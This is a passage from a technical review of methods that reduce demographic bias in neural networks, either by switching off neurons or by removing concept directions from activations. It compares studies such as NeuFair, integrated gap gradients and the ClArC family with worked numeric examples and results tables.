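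Averaging over the orders in which filters are switched on matters when filters duplicate each other. Suppose two filters carry the same harmful signal, so that accuracy is 80% with either or both on and 90% with both off. Switching off only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would miss both. Each has a Shapley value of −5 points, the average of a 10-point drop when it is switched on first and no change when it is switched on second. A real network has too many combinations to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and sample more often for filters that are hard to rank.

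Their fairness test used SqueezeNet, a small image classifier with 2,976 filters, trained on CelebA to identify gender. It was 98.0% accurate on CelebA but much less accurate on PPB, a set of portraits that they describe as balanced between Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They used half of PPB to find the filters that lowered accuracy most, then replaced each filter's output with its average. On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% and the overall average from 84.9% to 91.7%, while accuracy on CelebA dropped a little. Neuron conductance, a gradient-based ranking, reached only 88.7% after removing 105 filters, many more than were removed with the Shapley ranking.

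The averages suggest that accuracy fell for men. If the four groups count equally, a rise of 6.8 points in the average means their changes sum to 27.2 points, which is exactly the large gain for Black women. Ghorbani and Zou report that white women also gained substantially, so accuracy for men must have fallen by about as much in total. That would happen if removing the filters made the network more likely to answer "female", a milder form of what *NEAT* found in GPT-2.

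Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, measured each neuron's effect on the gap between two groups. They gave language models sentences with a blank, such as "The Gender of this lonely person is", and compared the probabilities of two words, $d_1$ and $d_2$, for example "female" and "male". Their score, integrated gap gradients, raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $w_j$ and adds up the changes in the gap:

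$$\text{IG}^2(w_j) = w_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \big|P(d_1 \mid \alpha w_j) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha w_j)\big|}{\partial w_j}\, d\alpha.$$

Since only one neuron changes along the way, the score equals the gap with the neuron on minus the gap with it off. If the gap is 0.30 with the neuron on and 0.22 with it off, the score is 0.08. A positive score means that switching off this neuron alone would narrow the gap.

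Liu and colleagues zeroed every neuron whose score was at least 20% of the highest. In BERT, this selected an average of 1.09 neurons for gender and 14.57 for ethnicity. They also ran a control on FairBERTa, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on text written to counter stereotypes. For gender and negative adjectives, zeroing the selected neurons narrowed the gap by 23% and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing randomly chosen neurons had very little effect.

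They then tested the models on StereoSet, which groups a stereotypical sentence, an anti-stereotypical one and a meaningless one. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotypical sentence to the anti-stereotypical one, and should ideally be 50. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to the meaningless one, and should ideally be 100.

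| Model | Neurons zeroed | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 56.9 | 87.3 |
| BERT | Integrated gap gradients | 52.8 | 86.6 |
| BERT | All neurons linked to either group | 51.0 | 31.5 |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa | Integrated gap gradients | 57.4 | 91.4 |
| RoBERTa | All neurons linked to either group | 53.8 | 30.6 |

The crudest method looked best on the stereotype score alone, where it came closest to 50, but it left both models worse than chance at recognising meaningful sentences, which the language score measures. Integrated gap gradients removed more than half of BERT's excess preference for stereotypes and about 40% of RoBERTa's, while lowering the language score by less than one point.

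However, the number of selected neurons doesn't measure how biased a model is. Liu and colleagues found about as many in FairBERTa as in RoBERTa (10.06 and 10.35 on average), although FairBERTa's stereotype score was almost four points lower. They suggest that FairBERTa's training moved bias neurons from the last layers to the first ones. But their threshold is relative to the highest neuron score in the model, so it would select neurons even in a model with hardly any bias.

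### Searching for a set of neurons

Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *NeuFAIR*, did without a ranking and searched directly for sets of neurons to switch off. Their tool, NeuFair, measures unfairness as the equalized-odds difference, the larger of the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. It uses a search method called simulated annealing:

1. Switch off a random set of neurons, within limits on the size of the set.
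2. Add one neuron to the set or take one out.
3. Compute a cost on validation data: the equalized-odds difference, plus a large penalty if the F1 score falls below 98% of its original value.
4. Keep the change if the cost falls. If it rises, keep the change with a probability that shrinks over time, so that the search can leave a dead end.
5. After an hour, return the best set found.

They tried this on networks with 48 to 384 hidden neurons, trained on five tables of personal data. The results below are averages over ten trained networks, measured on test data.

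| Data and attribute | Most neurons allowed off | Equalized-odds difference, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, sex | 50 | 11.6% → 7.3% | 0.667 → 0.652 |
| Adult Income, race | 50 | 8.3% → 5.0% | 0.667 → 0.656 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), sex | 24 | 2.5% → 2.9% | 0.967 → 0.954 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 24 | 3.0% → 2.2% | 0.967 → 0.954 |
| Bank marketing, age | 24 | 14.7% → 7.3% | 0.553 → 0.537 |
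| Credit default, sex | 20 | 9.0% → 2.7% | 0.530 → 0.519 |
| Medical expenditure, race | 135 | 20.6% → 8.4% | 0.533 → 0.507 |

This is the most direct evidence that switching off neurons can bring a classifier closer to equalized odds. The exception was COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, where there was little unfairness to begin with. Part of the improvement didn't carry over to new people. On the bank data, the difference fell to 0.9% on the validation data used to guide the search, but only to 7.3% on the test data.

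The repaired networks also made fewer positive predictions, which Dasu and colleagues give as the reason accuracy on the medical data rose from 78.8% to 85.3% while F1 fell. About 17% of the people in those data are positive cases. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the original network identified roughly 71% of them and the repaired one 44%. A network that predicts negative for everyone has an equalized-odds difference of zero, so making fewer positive predictions can narrow the gap by itself. The F1 limit rules out a network that predicts only negatives, but it still allows a partial shift in that direction. Comparing NeuFair with a stricter decision threshold on the original network would show how much the choice of neurons contributes.

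Removing a single neuron helped much less. Dasu and colleagues removed each neuron in turn, which gives the best possible result for DICE, an earlier tool that removes only one. On the medical data, the difference fell from 20.6% to 19.2%. Good combinations are also rare. In a network with 32 hidden neurons, they tested all 43 million sets of four to nine neurons, and more than 90% broke the F1 limit. Simulated annealing still came within 0.08 percentage points of the best set in each of five runs. An engineer who removes the top neurons from a list without testing them together could easily end up with one of the bad sets.

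### Ranking neurons by their reaction

Measuring a reaction is cheaper, because it requires only running the model on matched inputs. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "A man approached the officer on the street" and the same sentence about a woman. A neuron's BiasScore is the average size of the difference in its activation:

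$$\text{BiasScore}_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \left|\, \mu\big(a_{j,p}^{(1)}\big) - \mu\big(a_{j,p}^{(2)}\big) \right|,$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs and $\mu$ averages over the words of a prompt.

Ranking neurons by BiasScore is close to ranking them by their weight in a difference-of-means CAV. Averaging the differences before taking the absolute value would give a result proportional to the size of the neuron's weight in that vector. The order matters when a neuron's activation changes in opposite directions across pairs. For example, a neuron that changes by +1 in the first pair and −1 in the second has a BiasScore of 1 but a CAV weight of 0. Neither ranking measures how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

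The researchers zeroed between 1 and 40 neurons in three language models and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. For ambiguous questions, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and for the others, the text contains the answer. A positive score means that errors tend to match the stereotype, and a negative score that they tend to go against it. The table shows the scores for religion in English.

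| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Zeroing five neurons in the smaller model lowered one score and raised the other, and zeroing forty raised both. In the larger model, zeroing five neurons made both scores slightly worse, and zeroing twenty reversed the sign of one. The effects on the models' writing were also inconsistent. After the researchers zeroed five neurons for race, a police officer in one continuation searched a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him. With the same neurons zeroed, the continuation of a different prompt described neighbours who hated a Latino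 family, though the original continuation had not.

Martra and colleagues attribute this to the missing sign, since the list mixes neurons that strengthen a stereotype with neurons that weaken it. They contrast their results with earlier work on BERT, which selected neurons that pushed towards a stereotyped answer and found that removing them consistently reduced the model's confidence in that answer. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the changes may be noise. The ambiguous scores in the table are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests 600 questions, so the drop from 5.33% to 3.67% would be a net change of only ten answers. The experiments also didn't test the effect of removing randomly chosen neurons.

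Across four of the experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on tests of language, knowledge and reasoning after the neurons were zeroed. The researchers conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. But they zeroed at most 0.031% of the neurons, and removing so few neurons of any kind might well have little effect on a model's performance.

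An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, also choose units by how they react to examples, but they use the units of a sparse autoencoder instead of the model's own neurons. Their method, DebiasLens, trains the autoencoder on the last layer of CLIP's image or text encoder. For each group, such as women, it finds units that are active in at least 90% of that group's examples but in less than 90% of every other group's. It sets the one with the highest average activation to zero, then mixes the autoencoder's output with the original activations, normally in a 60 to 40 ratio.

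The researchers searched a collection of faces using neutral descriptions and measured Max Skew, the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the results and its fair share. With two genders, a value of 33.5 (after multiplying by 100) means that about 70% of the results show one gender. In searches for occupations, DebiasLens lowered gender skew from 33.5 to 21.5 when applied to the image encoder and to 16.2 when applied to the text encoder.

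A control raises doubts about the gender result for the image encoder. The skew in that test was 13.9 with the gender units off and 14.1 with random units off, so passing activations through the autoencoder accounts for nearly all of the improvement. This is probably because the autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly. The less precisely CLIP can match a face to a description, the more its results resemble a random draw from the collection, which has about as many women as men. Consistent with this, accuracy on a simple ten-class image test fell from 99.5% to 97.5% at the normal mixture, and to 59.1% when An and colleagues used only the autoencoder's output.

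Switching off the age and race units did reduce skew more than switching off random units. At full strength, age skew was 72.7 with the age units off and 90.1 with random units off. For race, the skews were 43.5 and 57.6. The age units also lowered gender skew more than the gender units did, and An and colleagues found that 40% of the 25 age units they examined were skewed towards one gender. An autoencoder trained on CelebA had a "female" unit that also responded to hairstyle, so autoencoder units can be entangled in the same way as CAVs.

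### Predicting the effect of removal

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether observing a network can predict what removal will do. Their interest was in brain implants, where doctors can't try out every possible intervention, and they used unfair classifiers as a substitute. They defined the flow of information about an attribute $Z$ through a neuron as

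$$\mathcal{F}_Z(V) = \max_{V'} I\big(Z;\, X(V) \mid X(V')\big),$$

where $X(V)$ is the neuron's activation and $I$ is the information that it adds about $Z$ when the activations of some other set of neurons, $V'$, are already known. The flow along a connection is this value multiplied by the size of the connection's weight.

Conditioning on other neurons catches a case that a CAV misses. Suppose two neurons each output 0 or 1 at random, and the attribute is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither output alone gives any information about the attribute. Each neuron's average output is the same in both groups, so a difference-of-means CAV gives it a weight of zero. But the two outputs together determine the attribute, and the flow through each neuron is one bit.

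Even a perfect measure of flow can't predict the effect of removing a neuron in every network. Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples. In the first, a neuron encodes gender but doesn't influence the output. In the second, a neuron carries no information about gender but controls whether another signal gets through. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0,\, g + w)$, where $g$ is 0 or 1 depending on gender and $w$ is the controlling neuron. When $w$ is −2, the result is 0 for everyone. Removing the controlling neuron sets $w$ to 0, which lets $g$ through and makes the result depend on gender.

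To test how often flow predicts the effect of removing a connection, the researchers trained 100 networks with three hidden neurons on artificial data and removed one connection at a time. Removing connections with a larger flow about the protected attribute tended to reduce bias more, but the relationship was noisy. Gradually weakening the connections or neurons with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. When the researchers reversed the ratio as a control, accuracy fell and bias increased. Results were similar on a modified version of the Adult Income data, where weakening whole neurons worked better than weakening single connections.

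The relationship between a connection's flow and the effect of removing it largely disappeared in a still tiny network with five hidden layers of six neurons each. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing a single connection rarely matters in a network of that size. Weakening several parts at once continued to give a useful trade-off, but they say they have not tested the method enough for use in real systems.

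### Carrying a repair over to other decisions

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing neurons found in one kind of decision also reduces bias in another. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer a seller, using 64 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people. The model suggested lower prices when the seller's name was associated with Black people. They measured this gap as the difference between the average prices, divided by the standard deviation of the prices.

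They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights and summing over the prompt. They then zeroed neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but not in the top 35% for white-associated names. They scored each attention head by the highest attention from any later word to the name. The table shows the average gap over ten products.

| Source of the pruned parts | Gap after pruning neurons | Gap after pruning attention heads |
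|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning removed almost all of the gap when the researchers chose neurons using the product in question, about two thirds when they used other products, and less than 40% when they used other kinds of decision. At least 98% of the answers stayed within the original model's range of prices. This tests only whether the advice is still plausible, not whether the model kept its other abilities.

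Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is only partly a general concept in the model and that the rest depends on context. They argue that the companies deploying a model should therefore share legal responsibility, because those companies know how people will use it.

Context may not be the only cause of this clear decline. For the last two rows, Ma and colleagues kept only neurons that appeared in the lists for all nine of the other prompts. Fewer neurons meet that condition when the prompts are more varied, and they note that the last version changed the model least. Some of the weaker effect may therefore come from pruning fewer neurons. Pruning the same number of neurons in each version would separate this effect from that of context.

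The selection rule is also a rough guide to bias. It selects a neuron ranked at 38% for Black-associated names and 37% for white-associated names, even though that neuron matters slightly less for Black-associated names, but it excludes one ranked at 1% and 30%. The rule always selects at least 5% of neurons, because the top 40% can't fit into the top 35%. Two random lists of that size would overlap by about 5%, so the observed overlap of 12% to 16% between purchases and other decisions is above chance but small.

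Other studies also found that lists of bias neurons depend on context. When Liu and colleagues used integrated gap gradients to find ethnicity neurons in BERT, about 11 of the 14.57 neurons stayed the same after they reworded the sentence, but on average only 0.34 did after they changed the pair of groups or the type of adjective. Martra and colleagues found more overlap in Llama-3.2-1B, where the top 1% of neurons for two categories, such as age and religion, typically had 46% in common. English and Spanish lists for the same category shared 23% to 33%. Many neurons may react to any mention of a social group, while few affect a particular answer.

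### Why the results differ

| Study | How it chose units | Model and task | Units removed | Change in fairness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and Zou | Average effect on accuracy for a balanced set of faces | SqueezeNet, gender from photos | Far fewer than 105 filters | Accuracy for Black women 54.7% → 81.9% | Slight drop on CelebA |
| Liu and colleagues | Effect on the gap between two groups | BERT, filling in blanks | About 1 to 15 neurons per attribute | Stereotype score 56.9 → 52.8 | Language score 87.3 → 86.6 |
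| Dasu and colleagues | Search over sets | Small networks, tables of personal data | 2 to 135 neurons | Equalized-odds difference down in six of seven tests | F1 down by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Martra and colleagues | Size of reaction to a changed word | Llama-3.2 and Salamandra, BBQ | 1 to 40 neurons | Inconsistent, sometimes worse | About 0.5% of general ability |
| An and colleagues | Activity in one group only | CLIP image encoder, image search | One autoencoder unit per group | Gender skew for occupations 33.5 → 21.5, mostly without the gender units' help | Image accuracy 99.5% → 97.5% |
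| Venkatesh and colleagues | Information about the attribute relative to the label | Networks with three hidden neurons, artificial data | A few neurons or connections, gradually weakened | Bias down by almost 10 points | About 2 points of accuracy |
| Ma and colleagues | High rank for Black-associated names only | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, price advice | At least 5% of neurons for a single product | Gap −0.59 → +0.07 for the same product, −0.37 from other decisions | At most 2% of answers out of range |

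Integrated gap gradients probably reduced bias consistently, while BiasScore did not, because they measure whether a neuron widens the gap and BiasScore measures only whether it reacts. The models and tests also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. Within single studies, methods that considered neurons together did better than simpler ones. Shapley values beat neuron conductance on the same faces, and NeuFair's sets beat the best single neuron in all seven tests.

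The poor fit in the larger network that Venkatesh and colleagues tested is most likely due to its size. One neuron is a third of a three-neuron network but a tiny fraction of the 131,072 in Llama-3.2-1B. NeuFair's success is also limited to networks with at most a few hundred hidden neurons. Ghorbani and Zou found that training matters too. When they trained SqueezeNet with dropout, which randomly switches filters off, it tolerated the loss of almost half its filters.

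Several of the fairness scores can improve because the model got worse. A damaged model drifts towards 50 on StereoSet and towards zero on Max Skew, and a classifier that rejects more people can narrow its equalized-odds difference. In the Llama study, the researchers divide the price gap by the standard deviation, so the result could shrink because the prices became more scattered, although they report consistent results with a measure that doesn't use this division. Accuracy for the worst-off group is harder to improve by accident, but raising it can lower another group's accuracy. An engineer needs at least one score that falls when the model is damaged, results for every group, and a comparison with removing random units.

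None of these studies compared its own measure with ranking neurons by a CAV, so they can't directly show whether a concept vector is a better guide. They are evidence against choosing neurons by the size of their CAV weights, because BiasScore gives almost the same ranking. Ranking by contribution (weight times gradient) should work better because it keeps the sign, but it still treats neurons one at a time and ignores error rates. When reliable outcome records exist, searching for sets of neurons to remove that improve the fairness measure itself is the stronger method. A concept vector is more useful for narrowing a large network down to a few hundred candidates for that search, or when there are no outcome records.

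## Removing a concept's direction instead of neurons

Switching off neurons 1 and 2 in the three-neuron layer closed the gap between pictures with and without the concept, but it also deleted everything else those neurons carried. Projection subtracts only the part of the activation vector that lies along the CAV:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v.$$

For the picture with activations (1, 2, 0.5) and the CAV (0.8, 0.6, 0), the dot product is 2.0, so

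$$a' = (1,\ 2,\ 0.5) - 2.0 \times (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0) = (-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0.5).$$

The component along the CAV is now −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The part of the first two activations perpendicular to the CAV, (−0.6, 0.8), is unchanged, and so is the third neuron's activation of 0.5.

The logit falls from 2.5 to 2.1. The derivative at the starting point was 0.4 per unit, which gives a predicted fall of 0.8, to 1.7. The prediction is wrong because the logit bends where the second activation drops to 1. Removing the first 1.67 units of the concept reaches that point and lowers the logit to 1.83, and removing the rest raises it to 2.1.

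The activation of −0.6 in the example is also a practical problem. Many layers apply the function $\max(0, a)$ and never output a negative number, so the rest of the network was never trained on such a value.

### Moving activations to a neutral value

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, set the concept component to a typical value instead of zero. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language, much as a classifier can get the right answer from an irrelevant clue. Their method, P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation), computes

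$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v + (z \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $z$ is the average activation vector of pictures without the concept. In the running example $z$ is (1.0, 1.0, 0.5) and $z \cdot v$ is 1.4. The picture's component drops from 2.0 to 1.4, which gives activations of (0.52, 1.64, 0.5) and a logit of 2.26. This time the derivative predicts the result exactly, because the shorter move doesn't reach the bend.

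| Component along the CAV | Logit, typical picture with the concept | Logit, typical picture without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Set to 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Set to 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both settings remove the gap. Setting the component to zero also adds 1.12 to the logit of a picture without the concept, which could raise it above a decision threshold.

P-ClArC needs no retraining. If the rest of the network is a weighted sum, an engineer can build the projection into the weights by replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot v)\,v$ and adjusting the constant. Weights of (−1, 2, 3) become (−1.32, 1.76, 3), which makes the sensitivity to the concept exactly zero. Anders and colleagues point out that the method relies on the strong assumption that the network encodes every other concept at right angles to $v$.

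They tested it on Adience, a collection of everyday face photos, with a network that identified gender with 94.0% accuracy. They removed the concept of a shirt collar, a proxy for gender because collars are common in the photos of men and rare in those of women. They worried that the network would classify women in collars as men. They computed the vector by using an SVM to separate men with collars from men without, which keeps gender itself out of the comparison.

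P-ClArC was used here to protect women, but at the deepest layer tested it corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and only 3.1% of those on women. It also turned 0.4% of the correct predictions for men and 0.9% of those for women into errors. Overall accuracy fell because correct predictions far outnumber errors. If the original network was about equally accurate for both sexes, then among 1,000 men and 1,000 women the modified network would classify about one more man and seven fewer women correctly.

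The problem seems to come from the vector. Heatmaps showed that it also responded to uncovered ears, which are more often visible in photos of men. In photos of women, it responded to a pearl necklace and the outline of long hair as if they were collars. The SVM was trained only on photos of men, so its training didn't require it to distinguish these features from collars.

Anders and colleagues got cleaner results with colourful plasters ("band-aids") that appear next to harmless moles in a collection of skin photos. Adding the plaster vector to the activations at one layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96. However, this recovery is expected because a projection cancels a shift along its own vector. The researchers acknowledge this problem and rely on heatmaps to argue that the vector represents plasters.

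Cyberey and colleagues begin their audit of language models with the same operation, moving the gender component to a neutral point. A company could use the model for its decisions after this step, but the researchers did not test whether the model's error rates were then equal for men and women.

### When the vector contains something useful

Projection can make a fair network unfair if the examples differ in more than the concept. Among the earlier applicants, 60 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women are qualified. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 for women and 0 for men, and a second outputs 1 for qualified people and 0 for others. The logit equals the second neuron's output, so the network doesn't use gender.

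The average difference between women and men is (1, −0.32). Scaled to length 1, the "female" CAV is (0.95, −0.30). After projection, the second neuron's output becomes

$$0.91 \times \text{qualified} + 0.29 \times \text{female}.$$

The network now gives every woman a bonus of 0.29. Men and women have the same average logit (0.54), but only because the projection has made the network depend on gender. This dependence moves the network towards demographic parity and may move it away from equalized odds, so whether it is desirable depends on the definition of fairness.

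An engineer can avoid this by comparing women and men with the same qualifications. The difference between the two groups is then (1, 0), so projecting it out doesn't change the second neuron.

### Teaching the network to ignore a direction

Retraining lets the network learn to use other features in place of the removed concept. In the same paper, Anders and colleagues introduced A-ClArC (augmentative class artifact compensation), which adds the concept to the activations of randomly chosen training examples from every class and retrains the later layers. The concept then appears equally in every class, so it no longer helps the network tell them apart.

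Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, act on the sensitivity directly. Their method, RR-ClArC ("right reason" ClArC), retrains the later layers with an extra penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla h(a) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the term in brackets is the conceptual sensitivity. In the running example, a picture with a sensitivity of +0.4 has a penalty of 0.16 before multiplying by $\lambda$, and one with a sensitivity of −0.8 has a penalty of 0.64. Squaring keeps positive and negative sensitivities from cancelling. The layers up to the one with the CAV stay frozen because changing them could move the concept to a different direction.

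The penalty can also apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues trained an image classifier to associate printed timestamps with the tench, a fish, then removed the association for that class only. The network still recognised digital clocks, for which digits are a legitimate clue, as accurately as before. P-ClArC and A-ClArC, which remove the concept for all classes, lowered accuracy on clocks and similar objects. Class-specific removal could also be necessary in a medical network if sex is relevant to one diagnosis but not another.

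Their test most relevant to fairness used CelebA. Networks trained to recognise blond hair had learned to associate collars with not being blond, because many of the training photos show dark-haired men in suits. The table gives percent accuracy on a clean test set, then on photos with collars. All the concept methods used pattern CAVs. The pixel penalty discourages the network from using the part of the image containing the collar.

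| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 82.8 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.6 / 58.3 |
| P-ClArC | 56.6 / 60.8 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.8 / 55.0 |
| A-ClArC | 93.0 / 90.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 96.7 / 60.6 |
| Pixel penalty | 93.7 / 91.2 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 95.4 / 75.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 93.6 / 92.6 | 95.8 / 75.3 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC gave all three networks their highest accuracy on photos with collars, though it lowered EfficientNet's accuracy on the clean set by 4.6 points. P-ClArC made one network slightly better, another slightly worse and the third far worse, possibly because the collar vector also contained information about hair.

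The pixel penalty did nearly as well as RR-ClArC on a concept with a definite place in the picture, which is not surprising. But when the unwanted clue was the brightness of a whole X-ray, the penalty left VGG-16's accuracy on brightened X-rays at 49.8%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%. Gender and race are more like brightness than like a concept with a definite place, so they are better candidates for a concept method.

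However, a penalty on slopes only constrains the network near the training pictures. A logit can be flat around each one and still change between them, so a network with zero sensitivity everywhere it was tested could still respond to a large change in the concept. The only way to find out is to test the network on pictures with and without the concept.

### How much the choice of vector matters

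RR-ClArC penalises only the direction it is given. Pahde and colleagues compared vectors in their networks that had learned to associate a timestamp with melanoma. They corrected each network with RR-ClArC, added the timestamp to every test image, and measured accuracy.

| Network | No correction | SVM vector | Pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 68% | 71% |
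| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 61% | 73% |

The pattern vector performed best in every comparison, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by two points at most. In VGG-16, the pattern vector also reduced the share of the explanation heatmap that fell on the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while the SVM reduced it to 55%. A filter vector partly points along unrelated noise, so some of the penalty applies to that noise.

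The pattern vector's advantage was small or absent in the other tests. For the real plasters in the skin photos, VGG-16 improved from 75% to 79% with the pattern vector and to 78% with the SVM, while the other three networks hardly changed because they had barely used the plasters. For brightened X-rays in the vision transformer, logistic regression worked as well as the pattern vector. All the concepts tested were marks or defects in the image, so none of the tests involved a protected attribute.

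### Removing a concept from several layers

A network can rebuild a concept from other information after an engineer removes it from one layer. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, apply a penalty at several layers while training the whole network. At each chosen layer, they fit a CAV by logistic regression, without scaling it to length 1, and add its squared length to the training loss:

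$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_k \lVert v_k \rVert^2.$$

If the concept examples and the counterexamples have the same average activations, logistic regression sets all the weights to zero. So the penalty pushes the two averages together. Because the layers change during training, the method has to update the CAVs at every step, which is slow. It also has to keep the activations at a fixed scale, because otherwise the network could shrink the vector by making its activations larger.

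The number of layers penalized affected accuracy in a test with handwritten digits on striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the penultimate layer, one network reached just 84% accuracy on digits without stripes. Also applying it to the network's widest middle layer raised accuracy to about 98%. The researchers recommend using the layers just before the network narrows, because compressing many activations into few tends to mix the concept with useful features.

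They then trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the concept to remove. The concept examples were men and women with brown hair, so hair colour could not enter the vector. They measured accuracy for whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair colour had the lowest accuracy.

| Training method | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% |
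| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9% | 68.2% |
| Method that uses each training picture's group label | 86.9% | 87.1% |

This is a fairness gain, and it needed no gender labels for the training photos, although the researchers used labelled photos to choose the settings. Training directly for the worst group, with full labels, did better. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the concept is the background, removing the concept made results for the worst group much worse. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are low-level features, which are harder to remove.

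Another of their networks distinguished professors from primary school teachers. After they removed the gender direction, a linear classifier could identify gender in the last layer only at chance level, while its accuracy for age and glasses fell slightly. The network's sensitivity to gender went from the largest in magnitude of the three concepts to the smallest. Yet the TCAV scores, which count only the signs of the sensitivities, still indicated that all three concepts were almost fully important.

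### Using a CAV to decide which layers to retrain

Adversarial debiasing trains two networks against each other. The first performs the main task, while the second predicts the protected attribute from the first one's activations. The first is also trained to make those predictions fail. This method doesn't require choosing a direction, because the second network keeps learning to use whatever information about the attribute is left in the activations.

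*Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024) uses CAVs to limit how much of the network this process changes. The researchers looked for the convolutional layers responsible for learning race and retrained the network only up to that point, which should preserve more of its medical knowledge. They tested the method on chest X-rays and mammograms from outside the training data:

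| Images | Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Original network | 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | Debiased network | 0.87 |
| Mammograms | Original network | 0.80 |
| Mammograms | Debiased network | 0.86 |

The mammogram network was trained on white, Black and Asian patients, and the new patients were mainly Hispanic, so the result suggests that a network can become more accurate for a new population when it relies less on race. However, these results are averages over everyone in the new data, so they don't show that the gaps between racial groups shrank. The X-ray network started out close to guessing, and race is unlikely to be the only reason. Differences between scanners and hospitals can also make a network much less accurate, and adversarial training may have removed some information about those too.

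### Comparison with ordinary fairness methods

Most studies of the ClArC methods report accuracy with and without an unwanted clue. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) also measured equalized odds. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect smiles in CelebA and treated wearing a necktie as the protected attribute, then repeated the test with hats. They selected training photos so that the attribute correlated with smiling to different degrees, and balanced the test photos.

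One study compared A-ClArC and RR-ClArC with two adversarial methods and with threshold optimisation, which gives each group its own cut-off and leaves the network unchanged. Every method violated equalized odds more as the correlation in the training photos grew stronger. Most still improved on the uncorrected network. An adversarial method that optimises fairness directly did best. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC also reduced these violations without using a fairness measure in training, but both lost some accuracy.

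The methods differed more in which parts of the image the network relied on. In saliency maps, RR-ClArC almost eliminated the importance of the necktie area in most of the groups examined. The better of the two adversarial methods also shifted importance away from that area. Threshold optimisation did not change the maps, as expected.

Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that improving fairness moves the network's attention away from the attribute, and that moving attention away improves fairness. The second claim is reasonably well supported for neckties and hats. The first can't hold in general, because separate cut-offs for each group can equalise error rates without changing how much the network relies on neckties. It is also unclear how the result would carry over to gender, which can't be marked with a rectangle in an image.

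The comparison favours training directly for equalized odds when that is the engineer's only goal and group labels are available. The ClArC methods are more attractive when labels are scarce or the engineer wants the network to stop using a particular clue.

### What a non-linear classifier can recover

Subtracting one direction does not always erase the concept, even from a layer with two neurons. In the earlier example with neuron A (attribute plus noise) and neuron B (noise only), projecting out the filter vector, (0.71, −0.71), replaces both activations with their average:

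| Attribute | Activations before | Both activations after removing the filter vector | Activations after removing the pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 3.5 | (0, 3) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.5 | (0, 1) |
| 0 | (3, 3) | 3.0 | (0, 3) |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | (0, 1) |

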